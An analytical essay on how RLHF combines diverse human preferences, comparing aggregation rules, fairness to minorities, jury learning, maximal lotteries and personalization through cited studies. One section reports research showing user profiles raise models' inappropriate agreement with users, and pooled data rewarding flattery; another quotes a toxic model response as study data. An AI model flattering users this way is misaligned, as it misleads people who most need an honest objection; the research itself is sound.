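Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same pattern of preferences, with five people choosing among colours, to argue that RLHF has the wrong aims. They think a response most people rank first should win, and the choice between two responses shouldn't depend on a third. A defender of Borda could reply that C is relevant. The minority ranks A below even C, while the majority ranks B second, which suggests that choosing A would upset the minority more than choosing B would upset the majority. This is weak evidence, though,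 because it depends on which other responses are available.

It also depends on how often each response comes up. Let w be the share of sampled responses that are versions of C. In this example, B's Borda score exceeds A's only if

$$0.4\,w \;>\; 0.1\,(1-w)$$

which means that w must be greater than one fifth. When models wrote responses independently, a traditional response came up only about 4 percent of the time by the rough estimate from Zhang, Milli and colleagues' data. If C were that rare, A would get the highest score, and the majority would get its first choice because the language model seldom wrote anything like C.

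Near-copies have the same effect. Suppose a set of six responses contains four slightly different versions of A, one B and one C, and annotators split evenly between versions of the same response. A comes first because C makes up only one sixth of the set, whereas B would come first in a set of three with one of each. Language models often produce such paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues report that standard Bradley–Terry training is sensitive to them, and describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. Someone still has to decide when two responses are similar enough to count as neighbours, and two answers about family duty might share most of their words but differ in the one sentence that matters.

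When a model's responses are too alike, a developer can ask it to write a varied set, but the proof may then no longer apply. The responses in such a set are not independent draws, so the scores need not follow the Borda count. The theorem applies again if every set contains exactly one response of each kind, because every pair is then equally common. A developer who uses varied sets should therefore record how often each kind of response was compared with each of the others.

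The proof's assumption about the reward model also matters, because in practice one neural network scores all responses and can't adjust one score without affecting others. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues for reward models that add up weighted features of a response. Even when every annotator prefers one response to another, the fitted model can rank them the other way round because doing so fits the rest of the data better. Later work extended the result to more complex models. These proofs show that such cases exist but don't establish how common they are.

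### How strongly people feel

A choice between two responses doesn't record how much the annotator cares. *Distributional Preference Learning* illustrates this with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. A reward model trained on all the users' choices gives a low score to information about the grant. This spares the majority a slight annoyance, but poorer students may lose their chance to afford college.

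More labels of the same kind won't solve the problem. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everybody. In one population, half the people value B at 3 and the other half at −1, so B is better on average. In a second population, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so A is better on average. If each person chooses the response they prefer, the labels split evenly in both populations. Any method that uses only the labels must give the same result for both, and it will be wrong about one of them.

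In real data, however, people don't always choose the response they prefer, and their mistakes can carry information. Suppose 60 percent of annotators slightly prefer A, valuing it 0.1 more than B, and 40 percent strongly prefer B, valuing it 1 more than A. On average, they value B more by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.34.

If all of them choose consistently, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons. Now suppose each annotator is less reliable when she cares less, so that her chance of choosing her preferred response is σ(0.1), or 52 percent, in the first group and σ(1), or 73 percent, in the second. The share of comparisons that A wins is then

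$$0.6\,\sigma(0.1)+0.4\,\sigma(-1)\approx 0.42$$

and B comes out ahead. With β at 0.1, the trained model would give A 98 percent of the time in the first case and 4 percent in the second. The members of the pool and their values are the same in both, and only their consistency differs.

A developer who demands consistent answers may discard evidence of how much people care. Removing annotators who hesitate discards this evidence, as does asking each person the same question several times and keeping only her most common answer. But annotators also hesitate because they are tired or confused, or because the instructions are vague, so inconsistency is a poor measure of how much people care unless the developer can separate these causes.

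The intensity of annotators' preferences matters if the developer consulted them for evidence of who would be harmed. But if they are voting as equals, a person who feels strongly has no obvious right to a larger vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* also warns that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views, since both produce a tie. Under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, a developer can tell the two apart with two comparisons per annotator, as long as both can be linked to the same person. The time an annotator takes to choose may also show how close the choice was.

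### How much people can lose on average

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how costly this missing information can be. They compare the model that training produces with the one it would produce if the developer knew exactly how much each person valued each response. Their measure, which they adapted from the theory of voting, is called distortion:

$$\text{distortion}=\text{worst case of}\;\frac{\text{best achievable average value}}{\text{average value under the trained model}}$$

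A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that people might get only half of the achievable value. Each person assigns each response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses the one they value more from a pair with probability σ(η × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two values. The number η measures how reliably people choose the response they value more, and is unrelated to the drift penalty β.

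If each annotator makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method of any kind can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

Gölz and colleagues suggest a plausible value for η by supposing that a person picks her least favourite response over her favourite 1 percent of the time. That makes η about 4.6 and the limit about 2.34, so in the worst case the best possible method delivers about 43 percent of the achievable average value.

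The proof uses a population in which 18.7 percent of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. With η at 4.6, every comparison splits evenly, because the minority nearly always chooses the special response and the much larger majority only leans against it. The special response has an average value of 0.187, compared with 0.081 for each of the others, but the labels don't show that it is 2.3 times as good. Collecting several comparisons from each person could help some methods find it, but not methods such as the Borda count, which reject a response whenever it loses narrowly to all the others.

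RLHF can do worse than this unavoidable loss. Without a drift penalty, its distortion exceeds the limit when there are three or more responses, but is at most the limit squared, or about 5.5 when η is 4.6. With a drift penalty, the worst case can grow exponentially as people more reliably choose the response they prefer. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the worst case has no upper bound. All of this also applies to DPO. Nash learning, which works from the win rates without fitting scores, stays within the limit of 2.34 in all these settings.

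The exponential case arises when annotators mostly compare responses that the model will hardly ever produce. Suppose C is the best response for most people and appears in nearly all the comparisons, but the starting model almost never writes it. The penalty then stops training from making C common, which leaves A and B. A has a little value for nearly everyone, while B is valuable only to a tiny minority. Both usually lose to C, but if the minority likes B enough that B beats C slightly more often than A does, B gets the higher score. The model then learns to produce B, although almost nobody benefits from it.

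A sensible precaution is to collect comparisons between responses that the starting model tends to produce. This rules out the example above, but Gölz and colleagues could not prove that it makes RLHF safe in general and leave the question open.

These are worst cases, so they don't imply that a typical prompt loses half its value. The calculation also treats each prompt separately and assumes that one person's satisfaction can be measured on the same scale as another's, which many economists and philosophers would dispute. Because it considers only the average, a model could have low distortion and still fail the same people every time. Gölz and colleagues therefore call high average value necessary but not sufficient.

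### How often a minority gets its way

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how often the smaller of two groups prevails when they disagree, which an average does not show. They studied a proposal for how self-driving cars should make ethical choices. The proposal represents each person's views as weights on factors such as whether someone is young or a pedestrian. The designers average everyone's weights, and the car picks the option that the average favours.

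Feffer and colleagues represent each group's weights as an arrow, and assume that members of a group agree perfectly. If the angle between the two arrows is φ, the groups disagree on a share φ/180° of all pairs of options. The average of the arrows leans from the majority's arrow towards the minority's by some angle ψ. For a minority that makes up a share α of the population,

$$\tan\psi=\frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\varphi}$$

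and the minority wins a fraction ψ/φ of the disputed cases. Working this out for two sizes of minority gives:

| Pairs on which the groups disagree | Cases won by a 40% minority | Cases won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 39% | 18% |
| One half | 37% | 16% |
| Five sixths | 26% | 6% |

The minority always wins less than its proportional share of decisions, and the shortfall grows as the groups' views diverge. A minority that agrees with the majority about most things gets nearly its full share, while one with very different views gets much less, even though a fair share matters most for that group.

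These figures assume that people report their weights honestly. If they don't, the majority can exaggerate its position just enough to cancel the minority's influence. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a stable state, in which neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed case. When the groups are almost opposed and similar in size, a stable state may not exist.

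Borda has a similar weakness. In the example with three responses, B wins because 60 percent of annotators put it second. If they falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5, so A, their first choice, would win with 0.6. A contractor who labels hundreds of unrelated prompts has little reason to misreport preferences and doesn't know how others will vote. An organised group that takes part in a public consultation on a model's behaviour might have both the motive and the information.

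The exact figures don't carry over to language models, because RLHF fits one set of scores to everyone's choices instead of averaging each person's weights. The trained model also doesn't always have to give the top-scoring response. At a β of 1, with two responses that were equally likely before RLHF, the model gives a 40 percent minority's preferred response exactly 40 percent of the time. As β falls, the model settles on one answer, and the minority again gets less than its proportional share.

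Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) argue against pooling in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. They define procedural fairness as keeping distinct preferences separate while training the reward model, and argue that standard RLHF violates it by construction. To test this, they simulated 971 comparisons by 60 annotators in three groups, which preferred concise, detailed or technical responses. They fitted a simple statistical model to the comparisons from three quarters of the annotators and kept the rest for testing. They then sorted the comparisons into three clusters and fitted a separate model to each.

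The pooled model agreed with the annotators' choices 46.9 percent of the time, while the separate models agreed 67.9 percent of the time. With separate models, agreement rose in all three groups, from 41.2 to 68.8 percent, from 56.2 to 63.5 percent, and from 40.3 to 73.1 percent. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 points to 9.6.

The overall gain makes sense, since no single score can rank short answers above long ones for one group and do the reverse for another. But the experiment doesn't support the claim that majorities dominate minorities. The paper calls the second group the majority and the others minorities, although all three had 20 members, so something other than size must explain why the pooled model served that group best. The change in the gap is also uncertain, because the test set held only a quarter of the annotators. That is roughly 80 comparisons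 per group if the groups were equally represented, so each group's figure could easily be off by ten points. The data were also noisy, despite the paper's claim that they weren't, because the simulated annotators followed their group's preference only 80 to 85 percent of the time.

The definition of fairness is also open to question. If it requires keeping every group's preferences separate throughout reward model training, any method that gives everyone the same scores is unfair, even if all the groups freely agreed to it. Separate scores work for preferences about answer length, because a model can give each user the length she likes. But they would not determine what a single model should tell the daughter when it doesn't know which group she belongs to, or whether her father's view should count too.

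## Choosing a different aggregation rule

A developer can combine the same annotators' judgments in other ways and get a different model. The question about the father is enough to compare them. Response A helps the daughter refuse, B tells her that children owe their parents a home, and C explains both views and leaves the decision to her. Sixty percent of people belong to an independence group and 40 percent to a duty group. Suppose, unrealistically, that the developer knows how much each group values each response on a common scale from 0 to 1:

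| Response | Independence group | Duty group | Average over everyone | Value to the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: helps her refuse | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B: children owe a home | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| C: explains both views | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A developer who maximizes the average chooses A. Standard RLHF also favours A here, because A has the highest average win rate. A developer who maximizes the value to the worse-off group (the max–min rule) chooses C. The two developers disagree about whether raising the average by 0.05 justifies leaving the duty group with nothing.

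### Majority vote on each pair

The smallest change to standard RLHF is to take a majority vote on each pair of responses before fitting the reward model, so that the scores follow the Copeland rule instead of the Borda rule. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a response that beats every other one head to head then gets the top score. In the running example, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so A wins again.

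The rule favours any majority, however slim, and discards its size. Once A wins every comparison in the data, the fit keeps improving as the gap between the scores grows, so no finite gap is best. The size of the gap then depends on when the developer stops training. A drift penalty of β = 1 would otherwise preserve a 60–40 split between two equally likely responses, but it can no longer do so.

The vote also needs several labels on each pair. Xiao and colleagues prove that standard RLHF already gives the top score to the head-to-head winner when each pair has exactly one label, and they offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice. But that response is only the winner among those labels, so the theorem doesn't show that the model reflects the population's majority. If a different random annotator judges each of the three pairs in the example, A wins both its contests only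 36 percent of the time, C does so 24 percent of the time and B 16 percent. In the remaining 24 percent, each response wins once and there is no overall winner.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues introduced a method called MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 that aims for responses like C. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, describe how it works. The developer sorts the annotators into groups, fits a separate reward model r_u to the labels from each group u, and trains the language model to solve

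$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big\}$$

Training therefore concentrates on whichever group currently gets the lowest average reward. The average covers all prompts, so a group could still lose on every question about family if it did well enough on other subjects.

Max–min does not take group size into account. In a population of 100 people split 60 to 40, if C is chosen over A, the independence group loses 0.45 each, or 27 in total, and the duty group gains 0.55 each, or 22 in total. If the split were 99 to 1 instead, max–min would still select C. Ninety-nine people would lose 0.45 each and one would gain 0.55, so the average value would fall from 0.99 to 0.55. Max–min would select C even if both groups valued it at only 0.05, because A and B are each worth 0 to one of the groups.

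A developer who thinks the larger group loses too much this way could guarantee every group a minimum and maximize the average beyond that. For example, a model that gave C 55 percent of the time and A otherwise would be worth about 0.30 to the duty group and 0.75 to the independence group. Somebody would have to choose the minimum, but the larger group's loss would be limited.

Max–min also needs values that are comparable between groups, and preference pairs don't provide them. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 1 to all the duty group's scores doesn't change the choices it predicts. But A would then be worth 1 to both groups, while C would still be worth only 0.55 to the independence group, so max–min would switch to A. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that rewards take a restricted linear form. That assumption makes the comparison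 mathematically possible, but it doesn't show that 0.55 means the same amount of satisfaction to both groups.

A small group supplies few labels, so its reward model is often poor. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated an early MaxMin-RLHF experiment on film reviews, the minority had to make up about 20 percent of the data before the model served it roughly as well as the majority. Their method, SharedRep-RLHF, learns a common layer of features from everyone's labels and then fits each group's weights on those features. When the minority made up 1 percent of the data, this method raised its average score on film reviews from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on the true preferences.

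On mathematics problems, SharedRep-RLHF scored 0.29 against 0.14 for MaxMin-RLHF when the minority was 5 percent, but MaxMin-RLHF did better when the minority was 15 or 20 percent. The groups in both experiments were simulated, and the researchers gave them some shared tastes. In the mathematics task, both groups put 20 percent of their weight on correct answers. A real minority with less in common with the majority would gain less from shared features.

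### Who counts as a group

Suppose the developer sorts annotators by gender instead of by their views on family duty, and 60 percent of men and 60 percent of women belong to the independence group. A is then worth an average of 0.60 to each gender, C 0.55 and B 0.40. Max–min now chooses A, although the people and their values are the same as before. A developer who never thinks to group annotators by their views on family duty will report that A serves the worst-off group well.

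Drawing finer groups doesn't solve the problem. If one annotator who valued all three responses at 0 counted as a group, the lowest value would be 0 for every response, and max–min would rank them equally. An algorithm can cluster annotators by their answers, which makes the decision about how to group them less visible, but the developer still chooses the number of clusters and the prompts.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) doubt that stable groups exist, because people's preferences change with context. People who agree about ageing parents may well disagree about medicine. That is a reason to define groups separately for each subject, though each group would then have fewer labels.

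How groups are defined can decide the result, so whoever runs the clustering algorithm shouldn't be left to define them. If the company is setting its own policy, it can choose the groups and take responsibility for that choice. If it has promised the public a say, the public body should choose the groups after hearing from people who think a proposed division hides people like them. Either way, the company should publish the list of groups and test whether other reasonable divisions would change the result.

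### Appointing a jury

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, lets a developer set each group's influence directly. A model learns to predict how each annotator would judge an item. The developer decides what kinds of people sit on the jury and in what proportions, and the system combines the predicted judgments of annotators who fit. The original work dealt with classification, but the same method could produce the scores for RLHF.

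A jury of 12 could score each response by averaging the value its members place on it. With seven jurors from the independence group and five from the duty group, A scores 0.58 and beats C, which scores 0.55. With six from each group, A and B both score 0.50, and C wins. The jury would choose C whenever the independence group held between 45 and 55 percent of the seats.

The developer's influence is at least visible to anyone who knows the make-up of the jury, and they can object to it. Few people could work out whom an ordinary reward model favours. But each group's share of the seats doesn't have to match its share of the population. If a 1 percent minority gets half the seats, the larger group loses as much as it would under max–min.

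The jurors are only predictions of real annotators, so they don't deliberate, and some are less accurate than others. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods of predicting individual annotators' ratings on 46 English data sets, though not jury learning itself. The methods did worse on annotators who disagreed with others more often. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the average squared error rose by 2.5 percent of the squared rating range. On a 100-point scale, that would raise a typical error of 20 points to about 25.

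This seems bad for people with unpopular opinions, whom a jury might be meant to include. But an annotator who clicks at random also often disagrees with others and is impossible to predict, so part of the effect may come from careless work. The study found no significant link between how many labels an annotator supplied and how well the methods predicted that person's labels. But it didn't experimentally vary the number of labels, so collecting more from dissenters might still help.

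### Several rewards that match the split

A developer can also stop looking for a single score. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues propose training several reward models and giving each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If reward model j has weight α_j, the predicted share is

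$$\hat p(y_1\succ y_2)=\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(y_1)>r_j(y_2)\big]$$

where the indicator is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The calibration error is the average squared difference between this share and the true one.

Two reward models reproduce every split in the running example exactly. One ranks the responses A, C, B and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.4. The best single reward model would rank them A, C, B and predict unanimous agreement, which is wrong by 40 percentage points on each pair.

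A calibrated set can be small even when the population is large. Suppose the developer could copy the preferences of k random annotators into k reward models and give them equal weight. If the true share is p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five reward models would keep that error to at most 0.01, a typical miss of no more than 10 percentage points, for a population of any size.

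In practice, the developer sees only the splits, not anyone's full preferences. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that finding an exactly calibrated set is intractable in general (NP-hard), even for a single prompt with every split known. They instead build a set by adding reward models one at a time, training each to correct the error that remains. In their experiments, the resulting sets had lower calibration error than the best possible single reward model.

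The researchers train a separate language model on each reward and suggest three ways to use the models. The system can show the user all the models' answers or merge the answers into one, which might produce something like C. It can let the user choose a model. Or it can pick a model at random according to the weights, so that the daughter gets A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent.

Picking at random gives the duty group influence in proportion to its size, but it isn't obviously better for that group than a compromise. The duty group would get an average value of 0.40, compared with 0.55 from the compromise, C. A daughter who asked twice could also get opposite advice.

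A calibrated set may also leave out a very small minority. The researchers want to exclude extreme reward models, which they identify by comparing each model's rate of disagreement with the population to the lowest rate among the available models. In the 99-to-1 case, the duty group's reward model disagrees with a random annotator 99 percent of the time and the other model does so 1 percent of the time, so the test would flag the duty group's model as an outlier. Removing it raises the calibration error by only 0.0001, although the group loses all its influence. The test measures how unusual a view is, so a developer who wants to exclude dangerous views has to judge their content separately.

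### Lotteries over responses

A maximal lottery is a voting rule that assigns a probability to each response. Let M be a table whose entry for two responses is the number of people who prefer the one in the row minus the number who prefer the one in the column. The probabilities π form a maximal lottery if

$$\pi^{\top}M\,\pi'\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every other set of probabilities }\pi'$$

So no other way of choosing responses would win more votes than it lost against the lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend this rule for language models. They show that Nash learning approximates it by training a model to produce responses that win comparisons against an opponent's.

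When one response beats every other head to head, as often happens, the lottery gives it all the probability. In the running example, the model would always give A, even if the majority were only 51 percent. The lottery spreads the probability only when no response beats all the others. Suppose a third of people rank the responses A, C, B, another third C, B, A, and the rest B, A, C. Then A beats C, C beats B, and B beats A, each by two to one, and the lottery gives each response a probability of one third.

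Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on the small language model Gemma 2 2B, using 2,048 simulated comparisons between three colours. When 60 percent of the simulated people ranked blue first, standard RLHF trained the model to answer red almost every time, while the lottery method trained it to answer blue. When preferences formed a cycle, the model trained with RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour, while the one trained with the lottery method gave each colour about a third of the time. These tests confirm the mathematics in a simple case, but choosing a colour is much easier than comparing long answers about family duty.

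A practical advantage of the lottery over Borda is that adding near-copies of a response doesn't change the result for the others. It suits a developer who accepts majority rule and wants a fair way to break cycles. It doesn't help a permanent minority or account for how strongly people feel.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

These rules disagree even when the data are complete and everyone answers honestly. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options, here called X, Y and Z. Four rank them X, Y, Z, four X, Z, Y, nine Y, Z, X, four Z, X, Y, and two Z, Y, X. Three established voting rules choose three different winners. Working out the maximal lottery for the same rankings adds a fourth result:

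| Rule | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Give 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second | Z wins with 25 points, against 24 for Y and 20 for X |
| Instant runoff | Remove the option with the fewest first places and transfer its votes | X beats Y by 12 to 11 |
| Ranked pairs | Drop the narrowest majority in the cycle | Y wins |
| Maximal lottery | Find probabilities that no alternative can beat | X 27%, Y 64%, Z 9% |

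The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can avoid every such difficulty. His theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one complete and consistent group ranking. Arrow also required that the group prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, and that the group's order of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. The only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's ranking always prevails.

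Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a developer should give up the last requirement and let the choice between two responses depend partly on other responses. Developers who use standard RLHF already do this, though seldom deliberately. Another rule, maximal lotteries, drops the requirement of a single ranking instead. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets versions of Arrow's conditions when the result can be a set of probabilities.

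In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) uses the theorem to argue that nobody can combine diverse preferences without imposing value choices. She concedes that its formal conditions don't apply directly to RLHF, because RLHF fits numerical scores to noisy choices instead of combining rankings. Her broader point is sound, since every rule in this section settles a conflict that some of the people involved would settle differently.

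But the theorem doesn't imply that aggregation can't work or that all rules are equally bad. It applies only to choices among three or more responses. With two, majority vote meets all of Arrow's conditions. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use comparable measures of value, such as the averages in the first table, although a developer needs a way to obtain those measures.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) shows that some aggregation rules are better than others by testing them against explicit requirements, or axioms. One axiom, Arrow's condition of Pareto optimality, requires a rule to rank one response above another if every annotator does. Another, pairwise majority consistency, requires that if some reward function could rank every pair of responses as the majority does, the rule must produce that ranking. A reward model that adds up weighted features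 can violate either axiom. Leximax Copeland, a rule that Micha requires to respect unanimous preferences, satisfies both.

The unanimity axiom deserves more weight than pairwise majority consistency. Overriding a unanimous preference is hard to defend for any purpose, because every annotator would reverse the choice. Pairwise majority consistency is easier to dispute. In the running example, it requires the ranking A, C, B, so a developer who thinks C is the fairest answer has to reject the axiom.

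The choice of rule depends on the developer's goal. A majority vote is reasonable when annotators are estimating a fact, and a calibrated set is better when the developer wants to record disagreement. Max–min or a guaranteed minimum makes sense when a group has a strong claim to protection, if someone can justify the choice of groups and scale.

### What the records can reveal

The developer's choice is also limited by the records it kept. Suppose it has millions of preference pairs, but each comes from a different anonymous annotator. The data show that 60 percent prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer A to C, and 60 percent prefer C to B. At least two very different populations would produce those figures:

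| Ranking | Two opposed groups | Five equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 60% | 20% |
| A, B, C | 0% | 20% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 20% |
| C, B, A | 0% | 20% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 20% |
| B, C, A | 40% | 0% |

With two opposed groups, C is a compromise that nobody ranks last. With five equal groups, 40 percent of people rank C last. Choosing C to protect the minority would therefore suit the first population but be badly wrong for the second, and a developer could not tell which population it had by collecting more comparisons of the same kind.

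This is called the identification problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons alone can't identify the hidden types of annotator, and that the developer needs rankings of three or more responses. A ranking helps because it links several comparisons to one person, and an identifier that connects an annotator's separate labels can do the same. If each annotator compared A with B and A with C, 60 percent would choose A both times in the two-group population, but only 40 percent would in the five-group one.

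Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues accept the limitation and aim only to match the splits. Their method therefore doesn't need identifiers, but the resulting reward models don't necessarily represent real groups. The two reward models in the earlier example would be perfectly calibrated for the population with five groups, even though 40 percent of the weight goes to a ranking that nobody holds.

The rules differ in what they need:

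| Rule | Result with 60% and 40% | Result with 99% and 1% | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | A | A | Several labels per pair |
| Max–min | C | C | Each annotator's group and enough labels from every group |
| Jury with proportional seats | A | A | Labels linked to annotators, and the traits that define the seats |
| Jury with equal seats | C | C | Labels linked to annotators, and the traits that define the seats |
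| Calibrated set, picking at random | A 60%, B 40% | A 99%, B 1% | The split on each pair |
| Maximal lottery | A | A | The split on each pair |

A developer that discards annotator identifiers to simplify the data set therefore can't use juries, and it can use max–min only if it recorded group membership some other way. Recruiting annotators from more groups doesn't make those options available unless the developer also records who gave each judgment.

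### Giving each user a different answer

Personalization adapts the model to each user instead of settling on a single answer for everyone. Gârbacea argues that pooled training serves an "average user" who may not exist, and that the losses add up across different qualities of a response. If people split 60 to 40 on each of formality, length and tone, independently, only about 22 percent are in the majority on all three.

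In the running example, a personalized model would give A to the independence group and B to the duty group. Every user would get a response worth 1 to them, so the minority would gain and the majority would lose nothing.

Gârbacea describes several ways to do this. A developer can put a summary of the user's preferences in the prompt, train a small set of extra weights for each user, or split the reward model into a shared part and an individual part. She answers the objection about cost by citing a system that serves thousands of these sets of weights from one graphics processor. She also cites gains of 15 to 30 percent on the LaMP benchmark over models without personalization. LaMP mostly tests whether a model can match a user's past writing and choices, so the gains are better evidence that personalization improves style than that it improves moral advice.

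She thinks style, length and technical level are suitable for personalization, but facts, safety and the handling of content that harms other people should stay the same for everyone. She would allow personalization on value-laden subjects only with transparency, user control and safeguards against reinforcing harmful patterns.

One objection to personalization is that people share many outputs. The daughter may show the answer to her father or brothers, and a government office that uses a model to write public guidance can publish only one version. People also need common standards to audit a model and hold its developer responsible. Gârbacea replies that personalization within fixed limits is compatible with common standards, and suggests setting those limits through open deliberation that people can contest. But that deliberation needs a pool of participants and a rule for combining their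 views, so personalization reduces the number of collective decisions but still requires some.

A second objection is that personalization can harm people outside the conversation. A model that adapts to the daughter gives her preferences full weight and her father's none, although he may lose a home. Gârbacea's principle is that behaviour that affects third parties should be the same for every user, but nearly all advice about other people affects third parties. Letting the daughter inspect and correct her profile protects only her. On such questions, a personalized model could adapt its tone and examples to the user while still telling every user what is at stake for the other person.

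Personalization can also encourage flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement when the model should correct or challenge the user. Putting a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a persona also raised the rate, even when the persona belonged to someone else. Long analytical text lowered it slightly. So some of the effect seems to come from the social setting rather than from knowledge of the particular user.

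The messages were designed to provoke the problem and the users were synthetic, so the figure doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use. A language model graded the answers, though it agreed with the majority of human graders on about 92 percent of a test set. The result is still relevant to the father's question, because a daughter who has made up her mind may most need to hear an objection.

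Pooled preferences can reward flattery too, but the amount varies between data sets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how often annotators preferred the more agreeable response with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. For mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. The annotators, prompts and instructions all differed, so the more diverse pool may not be the cause of Community Alignment's lower figures.

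Gârbacea answers worries about manipulation by arguing that giving everyone the same answer also influences them. She cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. This is also a fair objection to C. If a model explains both sides to millions of people and never takes a position, it may gradually make neutrality seem like the only reasonable position.

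Finally, the model has to identify what the user values, and Lowmanstone and colleagues' results suggest that it may do this least accurately for people with unusual views. Suppose a personalized model correctly identifies 90 percent of the independence group but only 50 percent of the duty group, and gives everyone else the wrong response. The average value is then 0.74, well above the average if everyone got A or everyone got C. But the average for the duty group, which is the minority, is 0.50, less than the 0.55 it would get if the model gave everyone the compromise response, C.

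Gârbacea recommends that a system ask for clarification or act conservatively when a user's preferences are unclear. In this example, the model should personalize its answer only when the probability that the user belongs to a particular group is above 55 percent, and otherwise give C. A new user has no history, so the developer still needs a default answer, and choosing it means choosing an aggregation rule.

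## Testing whether the pool or the rule is at fault

The calculations so far show that the pool and the rule can each change a model's answers, but not which matters more when a developer trains real models on real judgments. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, came close to testing this by changing both the pool and the rule within one set of human ratings.

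The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities on a five-point scale. Each of the 1,761 items paired a prompt about gender with one response. The responses came from an uncensored model, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. In one response, the model agreed with a user that Australian women are aggressive and stupid. About three people rated each item, and their ratings differed 85 percent of the time.

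The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on different versions of the ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1.

### Changing one step at a time

To test the effect of the pool, Ali and colleagues trained some models on women's ratings and others on the same number of men's ratings. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18 percent lower than women's. The models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

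Two other comparisons measured emotional awareness, which GPT-4o-mini marked as present or absent. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

To test the rule, the researchers kept the whole pool and prepared its toxicity ratings in five ways. They also converted the five-point ratings to coarser scales. Every version made the models less toxic than they were before training:

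| Version of the toxicity ratings | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | 0.242 |
| Five-point scale, average rating for each item | 0.229 |
| Five-point scale, majority vote on each item | 0.158 |
| Five-point scale, one annotator's rating for each item | 0.146 |
| Five-point scale, only items with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |
| Three-point scale, every rating kept | 0.225 |
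| Two-point scale, every rating kept except neutral ones | 0.198 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices had stronger effects than demographics. Comparing 0.242 with 0.035 can't establish this, because the first is the gap between a trained and an untrained model, while the second is the gap between two trained models. A fair comparison sets the gap between two rules against the gap between two pools. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.084 more than majority vote did, which is over twice the 0.035 effect of replacing men with women. But it lowered toxicity by only 0.013 more than averaging did, which is less than half that effect. Whether the rule matters more than the pool therefore depends on which rules and pools are compared.

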